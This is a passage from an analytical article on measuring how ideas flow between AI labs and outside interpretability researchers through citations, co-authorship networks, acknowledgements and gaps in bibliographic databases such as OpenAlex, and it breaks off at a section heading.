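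Prestige can also skew citations toward labs because their articles are more widely read, even when each citation is honest. A researcher who learns of an idea from a lab article will naturally cite that article. If the idea came from a forum post that the article cites, the researcher may never read or cite the post.

### Ideas that nobody cites any more

The most successful ideas, by contrast, become so familiar that authors stop citing their source. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation." All three papers study transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, but none cites the 2017 paper, mostly by Google researchers, that introduced transformers.

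Researchers also use newer ideas without citing their source. The 2021 Anthropic paper that proposed the "residual stream" introduced much of the field's current vocabulary. Gurnee et al. cite it when they use its terms, but Gao et al. and Arora et al. write about the residual stream without citing it. Gurnee et al. discuss superposition without citing Anthropic's 2022 study of it.

In these examples, the missing credit belongs mostly to labs, so counting references would understate how much outside researchers owe them. The academics complain that labs fail to credit them. Nobody knows which group is missing more credit, and the two gaps would not cancel out neatly because they affect different periods and topics. One could count how often papers use a term such as "residual stream" without citing its source, much as Giziński and colleagues tracked phrases in abstracts.

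Potts, a Stanford professor, argues that engineers often improve models by studying how they behave, and that this is interpretability research even when nobody calls it that. His examples include the methods that models use to keep track of word order. Researchers improved these methods after studying the weaknesses of earlier ones, and the improvements helped make very long inputs possible. Engineers who adopt such a method would normally cite the method and not the analysis behind it, so counting references to interpretability papers would miss the influence of that analysis.

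### References chosen by language models

Researchers increasingly use language models to find references and draft literature reviews, which gives citation counts another source of bias. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba and colleagues (2025) hid the citations in recent machine-learning papers and asked models such as GPT-4 to suggest references. The suggestions resembled the human choices but favoured highly cited papers more strongly, even after the researchers controlled for factors such as publication year and venue.

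If that result holds for interpretability, language models will tend to raise the labs' share of citations, because lab papers probably have more citations to begin with. The effect could also compound, since each new citation makes a paper more likely to be suggested again. The study tested older models working from memory. Current models can search the web and read papers before recommending them, so they may find obscure work more easily, though search engines also favour popular pages.

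Language models also invent references. In January 2026, GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 invented references in roughly 50 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025. That is around 1% of the accepted papers, too few to distort a comparison between labs and outside researchers. Citation counts would also omit most invented references, because a database can't match them to a real paper.

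Plausible references that nobody read are more worrying, because they match real papers and look like any other citation. They are most likely to be background or courtesy citations. Method citations should be least affected, because authors who build on someone else's method usually have to know whose it is. This is another reason to count method citations separately when measuring influence from papers written since about 2024.

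## Co-authorship between labs and outside researchers

Researchers usually know their co-authors, though they may cite people they have never met. Newman's *Who is the best connected scientist?* therefore uses co-authorship to map acquaintance among physicists, biomedical researchers and computer scientists, linking any two who wrote a paper together between 1995 and 1999. The same method can produce a co-authorship network of institutions. Newman warns that it overstates contact on very large papers. A paper with 1,000 authors creates nearly 500,000 pairs, most of whom will not have worked together.

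Nobody appears to have published such a network for interpretability alone. The closest studies cover AI safety or AI as a whole.

### A network of 200 safety papers

In 2026, social science doctoral students at Columbia University published a co-authorship network based on 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. The students chose the papers by hand to represent what people in the field treat as its canon. They started with landmark papers, added others they found through forums, social media and prominent researchers' publications, and compared the result with four expert reading lists.

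Some co-authors work together more closely than others, so the students gave each tie a weight. They describe their formula as Newman's, but it is a variant. The original is:

Newman's weight for two authors = the sum, over the papers they share, of 1 ÷ (number of authors − 1)

If two people share three papers, with four, two and three authors, their tie has a weight of 1/3 + 1 + 1/2, or about 1.83. Each paper adds 1 to the total weight of an author's ties, as if the author had divided their time equally among the co-authors.

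The students divide by the square root of (number of authors − 1) instead, which reduces the weight of ties from papers with many authors much less. On a paper with 29 authors, Newman's formula gives each pair a weight of 0.04. The students' formula gives each pair 0.19, so each author gets a total of 5.3, about as much as from five papers with a single co-author. The corpus averages at least nine authors per paper, so the change favours people who join large collaborations. The students don't say whether the weights affect the authors' centrality scores or only how the network is drawn.

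Institutions have a different formula:

Weight of a tie between two institutions = ln(1 + authors from the first × authors from the second)

The formula gives a collaboration a higher value when more people on both sides are involved. A ten-author paper with five authors from each institution has a value of ln 26, or about 3.3. With nine authors from one institution and one from the other, the value is ln 10, or about 2.3. A paper by a lab mentor and one student has a value of ln 2, or about 0.7.

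Over 95% of the authors belong to one connected group, meaning that a chain of co-authors links any two of them. In Newman's data, the largest connected group ranged from 57% of authors in computer science to 93% in biomedicine. The higher safety figure is weak evidence that safety researchers work together unusually closely, because following prominent researchers tends to turn up papers that share authors, and longer author lists connect more people. Newman's computer science papers averaged 2.2 authors, and their database was also incomplete.

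### Who is central

The students used two measures of centrality. Suppose three universities, A, B and C, have all written papers with one another, and a lab has written papers only with A. Every tie has a weight of 1.

Mosbach and colleagues applied betweenness centrality to papers. Here it is the number of shortest paths that run through an institution. The shortest paths from the lab to B and from the lab to C both run through A, so A scores 2 and the others score 0. If two paths are equally short, each counts as half.

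Eigenvector centrality depends on how central one's partners are:

Eigenvector centrality = (1 ÷ λ) × the sum, over all partners, of tie weight × the partner's eigenvector centrality

The constant λ is the same for every member and keeps the scores consistent with one another. A computer starts by giving everyone the same score, replaces each score with the weighted sum of the partners' scores, rescales them all, and repeats until they settle. If A's score is set at 1, B and C get 0.85 and the lab gets 0.46. B and C score well because they are linked to each other as well as to A, although nobody needs to go through them to reach anyone else.

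If the lab then publishes 100 papers written entirely by its own staff, neither of its scores changes, because those papers create no ties to other institutions. This helps explain the students' main finding about labs, which is that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind have the most papers in the corpus but rank well below elite universities on eigenvector centrality. The students conclude that labs are more insular than universities and nonprofits.

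That is a reasonable conclusion about who writes papers together, but the ranking also depends on a few papers with many institutions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey and colleagues, lists 19 institutions, which makes 171 pairs, and 136 of those pairs connect two institutions that are not labs. A few such papers can raise a university or nonprofit above a lab that publishes far more.

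The students also measured whether institutions prefer partners of their own type, such as universities working with universities. They found an assortativity of 0.087, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no preference either way. This is compatible with the finding that labs are insular, because assortativity counts only ties between institutions. A lab could write most of its papers alone and still choose its outside partners without much regard to type.

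Fewer than 10% of individual authors have more than one affiliation across the corpus, but they make up over 60% of the authors above the 75th percentile for betweenness. Most of them changed jobs mid-career, and only a minority left graduate school for industry or a nonprofit after their first papers. The students conclude that a small group of people with several affiliations connects the field.

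Part of this result comes from how many papers each author wrote. An author with only one paper in the corpus always has a betweenness of zero, because that paper links all of their co-authors directly. An author also usually needs at least two papers to appear under two affiliations. People who write more papers are therefore more likely to have both a betweenness above zero and several affiliations, even if changing jobs does nothing to connect people. Comparing authors who moved with authors who did not, but who wrote the same number of papers, would separate the two effects.

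### Objections to the hand-picked list

When the students asked for comments, some readers objected that 200 papers were too few. One pointed out that MATS, a nonprofit fellowship programme, had contributed to about 185 papers alone. Adding the papers listed by similar programmes would bring the total to perhaps 400 or 500. The same reader suspected that fellowships also explained why universities looked so central, since the programmes borrow mentors from other institutions. Another reader said that the corpus reflected what a few communities regard as canonical, and that the students should say so because it shaped their conclusions.

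Thieser, one of the students, replied that every hand-picked sample is opinionated, which was why they had asked for feedback. The students had considered selecting papers by a numerical rule but feared that keywords would misrepresent a fragmented field. They agreed that a larger corpus would be an important check and planned to try one. They also accepted that the universities might only appear central, because fellows may list their graduate programme as their affiliation.

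A hand-picked canon is suitable for studying who wrote the papers the field admires, but less suitable for measuring how often labs work with outside researchers. A small paper by a fellow and a lab mentor is less likely to become canonical than a major paper by a lab's own team, and leaving out the small papers would make labs look more insular than they are. The database described in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* has close to 4,000 papers, about 20 times as many as the canon. Its compiler began with about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had a language model keep those that were clearly about safety. This method is biased towards the topics of the first 350.

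### Conference papers, counted in two ways

A second project, also from 2026, covered all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences instead of choosing papers by hand. The conferences were ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model classified 2,328 of the papers (4.2%) as AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts. Interpretability was the largest of 17 safety topics, with 657 papers.

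Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and put 6.4% of those from 2025 under safety. This is close to the 6.1% for 2025 in the three-conference dataset, which supports the overall size of that dataset's safety category.

The project then searched the full text of the safety papers for the names of listed safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. A language model checked each match and decided which organisation had led the work. About 600 papers had a confirmed link to at least one of them. The proportion fell from 5 of 9 safety papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026, so most of the field's recent growth has come from researchers with no link to the listed organisations.

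Google DeepMind had authors on 107 of the safety papers and led 42 of them. Others led the remaining 65, about three-fifths. OpenAI had authors on 74 papers and Anthropic on 51.

MATS led the most papers, with 48, followed by Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, with 46. Their lead over Google DeepMind may come from the counting rules. A company counted as leading a paper only if its own authors led it, so one DeepMind co-author among university authors was not enough. A fellowship programme counted as the host even if it appeared only in the acknowledgements. The project was also more lenient with organisations that were not companies, and credited Mila with leading some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored. The gap between 42 and 107 is more informative because it compares one lab with itself under two rules.

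The project reports topics and organisations separately, so its published totals don't show how many interpretability papers each lab led or co-wrote. Its data files are public, so someone could combine the topic and organisation labels. If Google DeepMind's papers had the same mix of topics as the rest, about 30 of the 107 and about 12 of the 42 would be on interpretability.

The totals also give a rough idea of the labs' expected share of references. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together had authors on at most 232 of the 2,328 safety papers, or 10%. That figure is too high if some papers had authors from two of these labs, but it could also be too low, because the project estimates that it missed about a tenth of affiliations. In the three reference lists in the previous section, papers with at least one lab author made up 29%, 46% and 36% of the interpretability references. If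 labs write about a tenth of interpretability papers too, the three papers cite lab work about three to five times as often as expected. The ratios would be smaller if the 10% also included work from Meta and the rest of Google, and articles that labs publish only on their own websites.

### Why another study found little co-authorship

In a footnote, Strauss and colleagues report "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the companies and universities in their data, but they give no number. This is hard to reconcile with another study's finding that one lab appears on 107 safety papers and leads only 42, though the two studies counted different things.

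Strauss and colleagues studied generative AI research of every kind, and most of it was not about safety. They also compared five companies with only six American universities, so they would not count a paper by Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto as co-authorship between the two groups, or one by Anthropic and a MATS fellow with no university affiliation.

Their totals suggest that company researchers often wrote papers with people elsewhere. They found 2,157 papers with an author at one of the five companies, but after fractional counting the companies' share was equivalent to 1,527 papers. About 29% of the credit therefore went to outside authors, or 41% using the lower total in their appendix. Some of those authors may work at other companies, but universities outside the six are the most likely source.

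They also gave each author only one affiliation, even if the author listed several. Someone who works at both Stanford and Google would count for only one, so a paper by that person and a Google colleague could look like the work of a single company. The rule hides the multiple affiliations of some of the people who, according to the Columbia students, hold the field together.

### Joint papers across AI

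Studies of AI research as a whole generally show that papers written jointly by company and university authors are a small share of all papers but a large share of company papers.

Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, extracted affiliations directly from 20,549 papers at AAAI and IJCAI, two general AI conferences. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) covers natural language processing research. Zhao and colleagues summarise Färber and Tampakis's counts for AI as a whole.

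| Papers studied | Joint papers | Share of all papers | Share of papers with a company author |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a whole (Färber and Tampakis) | 3,800 | 5% | 72% |
| AAAI and IJCAI, 2010–2023 | 1,919 | 9% | 87% |
| Language processing, 2000–2024 | 14,652 | 25% | 90% |

The last two columns show that university researchers seldom write with a company, while company researchers who publish at these conferences usually write with someone outside industry. The last column is more relevant to how labs relate to outsiders, but these figures cover companies of every kind. At AAAI and IJCAI, Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba had the most joint papers. The figures also leave out company work that never went to a conference or journal, which probably has outside co-authors less often.

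The share of joint papers may have stopped growing. Yamauchi and Katsurai found that it rose from about 2017, peaked around 2020 and fell in 2022 and 2023. They also tested whether a language model could distinguish joint papers from those with no company author by their abstracts. The model did little better than chance, so the two groups don't seem to differ much in subject.

*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) compares the amount of collaboration between universities and companies in about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 with what random mixing of authors would produce. On an index where 1 matches random mixing, the values were roughly 0.33 to 0.47. For example, if 10% of authors worked in industry and every paper had four authors, random mixing would make 34% of papers joint, while an index of 0.4 would mean that about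 14% were joint.

People mostly write papers with colleagues in their own building, so an index below 1 doesn't prove that anything in particular separates universities from companies. Two universities would also show less co-authorship than random mixing would produce. A better baseline would be how often authors at one university write with authors at another. The classification also has errors. In an early test on the affiliations in 100 papers, GPT-4o-mini, the model the researchers used, was right 87% of the time. They later added a second step that used email addresses.

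### What a divided network looks like

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the separation between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers. They collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences, scored each paper by its safety and ethics keywords, and then linked authors who had written together. They did not compare labs with outside researchers, but their methods would work for that comparison.

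Of the ties between authors, 83.1% were within one community. Random mixing between groups of these sizes would give very roughly 40 to 50%, depending on how you count authors who work on both subjects, so the division is real. The same percentage would be little evidence of a division between lab staff and outside researchers. If lab staff were 10% of interpretability authors, random mixing would keep 82% of ties within a group (0.9² + 0.1²), almost entirely because outsiders would mostly have ties to other outsiders.

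Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the safety and ethics communities, and they describe the network as dependent on a few brokers. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors and left the ties unchanged, the same 1% were still on 52.9% of the paths. Most of the concentration would therefore exist in any network with a few very well-connected people. Their fragility test has a similar problem. After they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the top 1% were on none of the paths, but this also happened in their randomised networks. The top 1% is only about 46 people, so they had probably removed the whole group.

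The share of author pairs connected within five steps is better evidence of separation. It was 16.9% for pairs with one safety and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. The difference is modest, and a similar test of labs and outside researchers would be worth running.

Two of their choices would cause problems in a study of interpretability. They dropped authors with only one paper, 78% of the total, because the network was otherwise too sparse to analyse. That rule would remove a fellow who wrote one paper with a lab mentor and then left research, along with the tie between the lab and an outsider. The other problem is deciding which papers belong to the field. When Silva applied a narrower definition of safety to the papers they had labelled as safety, only 27.3% qualified, and only 19.2% of those on explainability.

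### Why co-authorship doesn't show direction

Co-authorship, unlike citation, has no direction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has 29 authors, five of them from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Of the 406 possible pairs of authors, 120 link a lab author to one of the other 24. These ties don't show whether the lab staff brought their ideas to the review or picked up ideas from the others.

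According to a note in the paper, the safety organisation Apollo Research wrote the text as a synthesis of the authors' views, on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. This suggests that outsiders decided how the views fitted together. According to the same note, the text doesn't necessarily reflect the views of any one author, so even co-authorship doesn't prove agreement.

The listed affiliations also leave out past employers. William Saunders, listed under the nonprofit METR, had worked at OpenAI, and Tom McGrath, listed under Goodfire, had worked at Google DeepMind. At least seven of the 29 had worked at a lab, though only five count as lab authors. Jeff Wu joined Anthropic after doing the work, and counting him as an outsider would cut the number of ties between labs and outsiders from 120 to 100.

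Many lab researchers meet outsiders by mentoring them in fellowships. In the summer 2024 MATS programme, fellows spent ten weeks in Berkeley on research projects, some in mechanistic interpretability. Mentors can pass on knowledge such as which questions they think are worth asking and which experiments have already failed. Fellows also contribute ideas, as when an Anthropic fellow invented natural language autoencoders. In either case, a single joint paper may be the only record of the exchange.

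Fellowships also help to create new outside groups. One scholar from the summer 2024 programme co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools and is one of the 19 institutions on the *Open Problems* list. A mentor's influence may continue there for years without another joint paper.

Mentors are likely to score highly on betweenness whether ideas pass from mentor to fellow or from fellow to mentor. In Newman's physics network, an average of 64% of the shortest paths to a scientist ran through one of that scientist's collaborators. For a fellow with one or two papers, that collaborator will often be the mentor. A lab researcher who supervises ten fellows from ten universities would appear to connect them even if all the ideas came from the fellows.

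First authorship may indicate who directed the research. Yamauchi and Katsurai found that about 80% of joint papers had an academic first author and concluded that academia leads these collaborations. However, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work, and a doctoral student on a company internship may list their university. A paper could therefore count as led by academia even if the company chose the problem, supplied the computing power and supervised the project.

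Researchers who change jobs can carry ideas between labs and outside groups without creating a co-authorship tie between them. Hoagy Cunningham brought knowledge of sparse autoencoders to Anthropic, but an all-Anthropic author list shows no link to outside researchers. The same happens when someone leaves a lab for a university or start-up and writes only with new colleagues.

Researchers often move between academia and industry. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a finding by Ahmed and others that 70% of people with new doctorates in AI go straight into industry. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* reports that Jurowetzki and colleagues found that moves from academia to industry were rising. Strauss and colleagues note that academic experts constantly move to company labs and back, but they did not study this form of exchange.

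Ideas from a collaboration can also reach a lab that took no part in it. Two doctoral students wrote the 2024 paper on transcoders with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, but the clearest use of their work by a lab was in Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, a connection recorded only in the reference list.

One way to estimate whether an idea came from the lab or from outside is to look at what each author had published before the joint paper. If the outside authors had already written about a technique and the lab authors had not, the idea probably came from outside. This would work reasonably well for established researchers, whose earlier papers are easy to find. It would often fail for fellows, who may have published nothing before, and for lab staff whose earlier work on the subject was internal.

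## What acknowledgements add

Acknowledgements show who helped whom, which co-authorship does not. *Examining influential factors for acknowledgements classification using supervised learning* lists the types of help that earlier studies identified: access, discussion with peers, and moral, technical, clerical, financial and editorial support. In interpretability, the most relevant kinds are comments on drafts, mentorship, money, computing power and access to a model. Acknowledgements are often the only public record of comments and mentorship.

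Author lists may miss most of the contributions to a paper. *The sum of it all* (Paul-Hus, Mongeon and colleagues, 2016) summarises a 2002 study in which Laudel interviewed researchers and analysed 133 publications. About half of all contributions received no public credit and a third received only an acknowledgement, leaving roughly a sixth credited through authorship. If interpretability is similar, reading acknowledgements as well as author lists would reveal about three times as many contributions as reading author lists alone.

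### Thanks as data

Paul-Hus and colleagues studied the acknowledgements of about a million papers from 2015. They found that 24% of all papers that year thanked at least one named person. The share ranged from 45% in earth and space science to 12% in professional fields, and was 18% in engineering and technology. These figures are too low because their source, the Web of Science database, stores acknowledgements only if they mention funding.

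A database that records acknowledgements only when they declare a grant would badly distort a comparison between labs and outside researchers. Lab staff usually have no grant to declare, so the database would omit most of their acknowledgements while keeping those of academics with grants, and labs would appear to thank almost nobody.

Rose and Georg (2021), in *What 5,000 Acknowledgements Tell Us About Informal Collaboration in Financial Economics*, collected acknowledgements by hand from 5,784 papers in six finance journals. Of the 14,787 researchers in their data, 56% appeared only as commenters and never as authors, so a co-authorship network of the same papers would omit them all. Rose and Georg built a network in which ties run from the person who commented to the person who wrote:

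Weight of the tie from a commenter to an author = the sum, over the author's papers that thank the commenter, of 1 ÷ (number of authors)

In the kind of acknowledgement network that Rose and Georg studied, a paper with two authors that thanked Neel Nanda would give him a tie of 0.5 to each of them. A researcher's position in the network helped to predict how much they would publish over the next three years, even after Rose and Georg accounted for recent output and position in the co-authorship network. Acknowledgements therefore contain some information that author lists lack. Rose and Georg don't claim that comments on drafts caused researchers to publish more, and productive authors may find it easier to get well-connected people to read their drafts.

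Two of their choices would need to change for interpretability. They left out commenters whom authors identified as industry professionals, which could remove lab staff. Their formula also gives each commenter a total of 1 per paper, so one of 35 commenters counts as much as a paper's only commenter unless the researcher also divides by the number of people thanked.

Whether a helper is named as an author or only thanked depends partly on status. In *Dissecting the Gender Divide*, Kusumegi, Acuña and Sano (2025) compared how often people who did the same kind of work became authors, using 19,885 papers from PLOS journals, with medicine and biology the largest fields. For investigation and analysis, researchers in the most cited tenth tended to get authorship more often than those in the least cited tenth.

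If the same is true of interpretability, a well-known lab mentor may be listed as an author for help that would get a junior outsider only an acknowledgement. Author lists would then show a larger share of the help labs give outsiders than of the help outsiders give labs.

### A search of 2,300 safety papers

The project that classified 55,794 conference papers found some of its links between safety papers and organisations in the acknowledgements. Its software searched the opening page and acknowledgements of about 2,300 papers for organisation names, and a language model classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a mere mention. Without that step, the count would include false links, since a paper that tests Claude may name Anthropic in its abstract without any connection to the company.

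Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, received credit in 120 papers, about 5% of those searched and a fifth of the roughly 600 with a confirmed link to a listed organisation. The next most credited philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8.

These figures count papers, not dollars, and they probably miss some papers. For example, Open Philanthropy has funded MATS, but a MATS fellow may thank only MATS. Open Philanthropy also renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so a search has to include both names. *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements* (2016) warns that reporting varies with the research topic, journal, funder and country. A funder that insists on a credit will therefore look more important than one that doesn't. Gnewuch and Ruas's funding groups have the same weakness because they also came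 from acknowledgements.

A credit to Open Philanthropy shows that money from outside the labs paid for some of the work. It doesn't show whether the funder suggested the question or only wanted to support the applicant. It also doesn't rule out lab support, because a paper can acknowledge both a charity's grant and free use of a lab's models.

Searching acknowledgements is most useful for finding fellowship papers. Some papers credited to MATS would probably look like ordinary university papers from their author lists alone, though the published totals don't show how many.

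The project estimates that it missed a tenth of affiliations. It probably missed a larger share of mentorship, because the software read only the first part of the acknowledgements and some authors thank their mentors deep in an appendix.

### What individual credits reveal

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, applies the same method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It thanks 35 people for feedback on an early version that helped improve it. The list doesn't give employers, but at least nine of the readers were outside researchers, including Yonatan Belinkov and Yaniv Nikankin of the Technion and the Columbia neuroscientist Larry Abbott. At least eight worked at two competing labs, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

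Belinkov's name is interesting because of the 2023 complaint that a paper on reading and controlling models had ignored years of academic work. Two years later, Belinkov commented on an Anthropic draft, which is decent evidence that the two communities were in contact by then.

The acknowledgement isn't evidence of what Belinkov's comments changed, and Nikankin's case shows why that is hard to work out. The Anthropic paper discusses a proposal by Nikankin and colleagues that language models do arithmetic with a large collection of rules of thumb instead of one coherent procedure. One would need the draft that Nikankin read to find out whether it already included this discussion.

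Some credits in the same acknowledgements are more specific. The authors thank Senthooran Rajamanoharan of Google DeepMind for discussing how to implement JumpReLU sparse autoencoders, a variant he and colleagues had introduced in 2024. They also thank Anthropic's pretraining and fine-tuning teams, who trained the model under study, Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose internals only Anthropic could examine.

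The natural language autoencoder paper credits Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt even more precisely, naming an idea and a year. Both worked at the nonprofit Redwood Research when they wrote their proposal, so the credit shows that outsiders had the idea early, but not that the lab got it from them. Roger's later advice is more likely to have influenced the lab.

Anthropic sometimes publishes outside readers' comments on its research. In 2026 its researchers reported that a language model contains something like a global workspace. In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that people become conscious of information when many processes in the brain can use it at once. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic explains that it invited several experts to comment, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped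 develop the theory and whose model, Anthropic says, inspired much of the work.

A reference list would record the debt to the theory but not the exchanges that followed. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, write that they had several rounds of exchanges with Jack Lindsey in May and June, and that the Anthropic report was still changing during that time, "partly in response to our queries". They italicized the sections of their commentary that discuss later findings.

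This is the clearest evidence among these examples that outside comments changed a lab's paper. It is also unusual because it comes from the people who gave the help. The italics separate earlier findings from later ones, but the commenters' questions didn't necessarily prompt the later ones. Anthropic also chose whom to invite, so the exchange is little evidence of how the lab responds to criticism it didn't ask for.

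**Fellowships.** The MATS website names Joshua Engels as the fellow on a paper by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues. They tested whether sparse autoencoders help to detect concepts in a model's activations, and found no consistent improvement over simpler methods. Two of the five authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind. The author list already shows the link to the lab, and the website adds that Engels was in the MATS programme. Neither shows whether the lab researchers or their co-authors proposed the test, which is the most useful thing to know because the paper casts doubt on a technique that labs had made popular.

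Credits also appear outside the affiliations and acknowledgements, so a program that reads only those would miss them. For example, an article in Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* has "Anthropic Fellows Program" in its heading, lists three authors, and credits a fourth person as editor.

In the April 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, five Anthropic researchers summarised four recent papers by other groups. The summaries are a dated record that lab staff had read the work closely, though they aren't acknowledgements. One of the papers, by Wes Gurnee, then at MIT, found that the small errors a sparse autoencoder makes when reconstructing a model's activations disturb the model's predictions more than random errors of the same size.

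The Anthropic researchers write that new analyses in the same issue further clarify Gurnee's finding. They don't say whether the finding prompted the analyses or the team had already started them. Gurnee later joined Anthropic, as did Samuel Marks, the first author of another of the four papers, so the list also shows that the lab was paying attention to people it later hired.

### Courtesy and prestige

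Authors can also thank people strategically, for reasons unrelated to the help they gave. According to Rose and Georg, an author may thank a harsh critic in the hope that the journal's editor will choose someone else as referee, or thank famous people to make the paper look better.

They doubt that either is common. Half of the papers thank someone whom no other paper in the data thanks, and most authors list names alphabetically, which doesn't make the famous ones stand out. The number of thanks a researcher receives also correlates only weakly with their publication record (at most 0.38). This is good evidence against widespread name-dropping, but an author may still choose draft readers partly for their reputation. An analysis of 1,218 articles in the five leading economics journals concluded that gratitude and strategy each explain only part of the pattern, and advised extreme caution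 in using acknowledgements to study collaboration.

Interpretability researchers should have less reason to thank someone just to avoid having them as a referee. The main machine-learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers and tell authors to leave out acknowledgements until the paper is accepted. Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability work on its own website, where no editor chooses referees. Researchers could still thank people for their prestige. The 35 readers of Anthropic's 2025 paper include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the world, though he is fourth on the list because the names are in alphabetical order.

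The field's small size is probably a bigger problem than vanity when interpreting acknowledgements. In the April 2024 issue, Anthropic's researchers estimated that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions, and their own team had 17 people. In a field that small, most people know one another, so a long list of readers partly reflects who is on good terms with whom.

### Names that software gets wrong or authors leave out

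Acknowledgements have no standard form. Paul-Hus and Desrochers (2019), in *Acknowledgements are not just thank you notes*, sorted 3,754 sentences by hand into 13 categories and found that disclaimers were also an important part of the text. A program that collects every name will therefore include some people who aren't being thanked. Paul-Hus and colleagues, for example, had to remove papers' own authors, who were named in statements that they had contributed equally.

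Software also misclassifies institutions as people. For *Citations and gender diversity in reciprocal acknowledgement networks* (2021), researchers extracted 338,027 names from PLOS papers and had to delete "Albert Einstein" and "Mary Curie", which came from the names of institutions. In interpretability papers, software could easily misclassify the AI model Claude as a person.

The next step is to match each name to a person, and then to an employer. In Kusumegi and colleagues' data, only 30% of 63,343 thanked people were linked to a scholarly record. Rose and Georg, who checked many names by hand, matched 78% of their commenters. Matching would probably work well for Nanda or Belinkov. It would probably work badly for engineers and new fellows, who may have published nothing and whose help is least likely to appear anywhere else.

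Authors also forget to thank people, even when they have clear instructions. Cochrane, a nonprofit that publishes reviews of medical evidence, regularly updates its reviews and tells authors to thank anyone who wrote the previous version but has since left the team, so it is possible to check who should have been thanked. *Attribution of credit in acknowledgements* (Salandra, Miraldo and Criscuolo, 2026) examined 2,091 reviews with at least one update and found that, of those with former authors to thank, 40% left out at least one.

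Most of the omissions looked like carelessness. Of the people left out, 88% were in reviews that thanked none of the earlier authors, so the teams had not singled anyone out. Interpretability has no comparable rule about whom to thank, so its omission rate could easily be higher. A lab paper that thanks no outside researchers is therefore only weak evidence that none helped.

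## Work that the records do not contain

Some interpretability research is public but missing from the databases that citation studies use, so researchers have to collect it by hand. Other research never leaves the company that did it, and they can only estimate how much it might change the result.

### Anthropic's missing papers

Strauss and colleagues found no records for Anthropic when they searched OpenAlex by ROR ID, a code that identifies research organisations. This shows only that no record carried Anthropic's code. Anthropic posts many of its papers on the preprint server arXiv, and Strauss and colleagues say that OpenAlex includes most arXiv papers, so much of Anthropic's work was probably in the database without a link to the company.

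Gaps in the records can distort a citation count. When a paper is missing, its reference list is missing too, and when only an affiliation is missing, the paper can end up in the wrong group. Suppose nine Anthropic employees and one MIT professor write a paper, and the database lists only the MIT affiliation. A program will then classify the paper as academic and count all its references as citations from academia.

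According to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025), about 51% of AI publications in OpenAlex have missing affiliations. OpenAlex also drops affiliations after the hundredth author, according to *Affiliation loss in 100+ authors works*, a post on its user forum. This hardly affects interpretability papers, but labs' reports on whole models can have hundreds of authors.

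It is unclear whether OpenAlex still lacks Anthropic. After a new version came out in November 2025, users reported that fewer records had affiliations. *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, from the German university library SUB Göttingen, describes records that name the authors but not their institutions. OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* then announced a repair that had restored institution codes for about 20 million works. Missing institution codes probably hid Anthropic's papers, so the zero may be out of date. The repair would not have added articles that exist only on Anthropic's website.

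Anyone planning a count could settle this in an afternoon by looking up each paper listed on Anthropic's website and noting whether the record exists, names Anthropic and includes references. They should also give the download date, since the figures for a single year can differ between downloads.

Miura (2025), an OpenAlex user, calculated that the database was also missing about 24% of arXiv's computer science articles, compared with under 2% of articles on most other preprint servers. The missing articles dated mostly from 2007 to 2021. Much of the academic work on probing comes from the end of that period, while most lab papers on the internals of language models are later. If the gap affects interpretability, it removes more references to outside work than to lab work. But many of the older papers also have a conference record, which would reduce the loss.

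Other databases have different gaps. ETO's *Anthropic*, a page in a company tracker built partly on the commercial database Web of Science, lists 9 AI research articles by Anthropic researchers up to 2024. Strauss and colleagues, who also collected papers from the company's website, had 62 up to March 2025, even after fractional counting. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) uses Semantic Scholar instead of OpenAlex because it indexes preprints directly, but matched only 77% of the 36,113 papers submitted to the ICLR conference from 2017 to 2025. The rest were mostly rejected papers that their authors never reposted as preprints. Anyone can read them on the conference's review site, so databases also miss public work from outside the labs.

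A paper can also go missing because it has two versions. This seems to have happened to the OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations that Strauss and colleagues lacked, since its earlier version had a different title. *Scaling Monosemanticity* could have a similar problem. A database that has only the 2026 preprint would date the work two years late and might lose the citations to Anthropic's 2024 web version. In a study that matched papers by date, a 2025 paper that cited the work would then appear to cite something that didn't exist yet.

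### What missing lab papers do to the count

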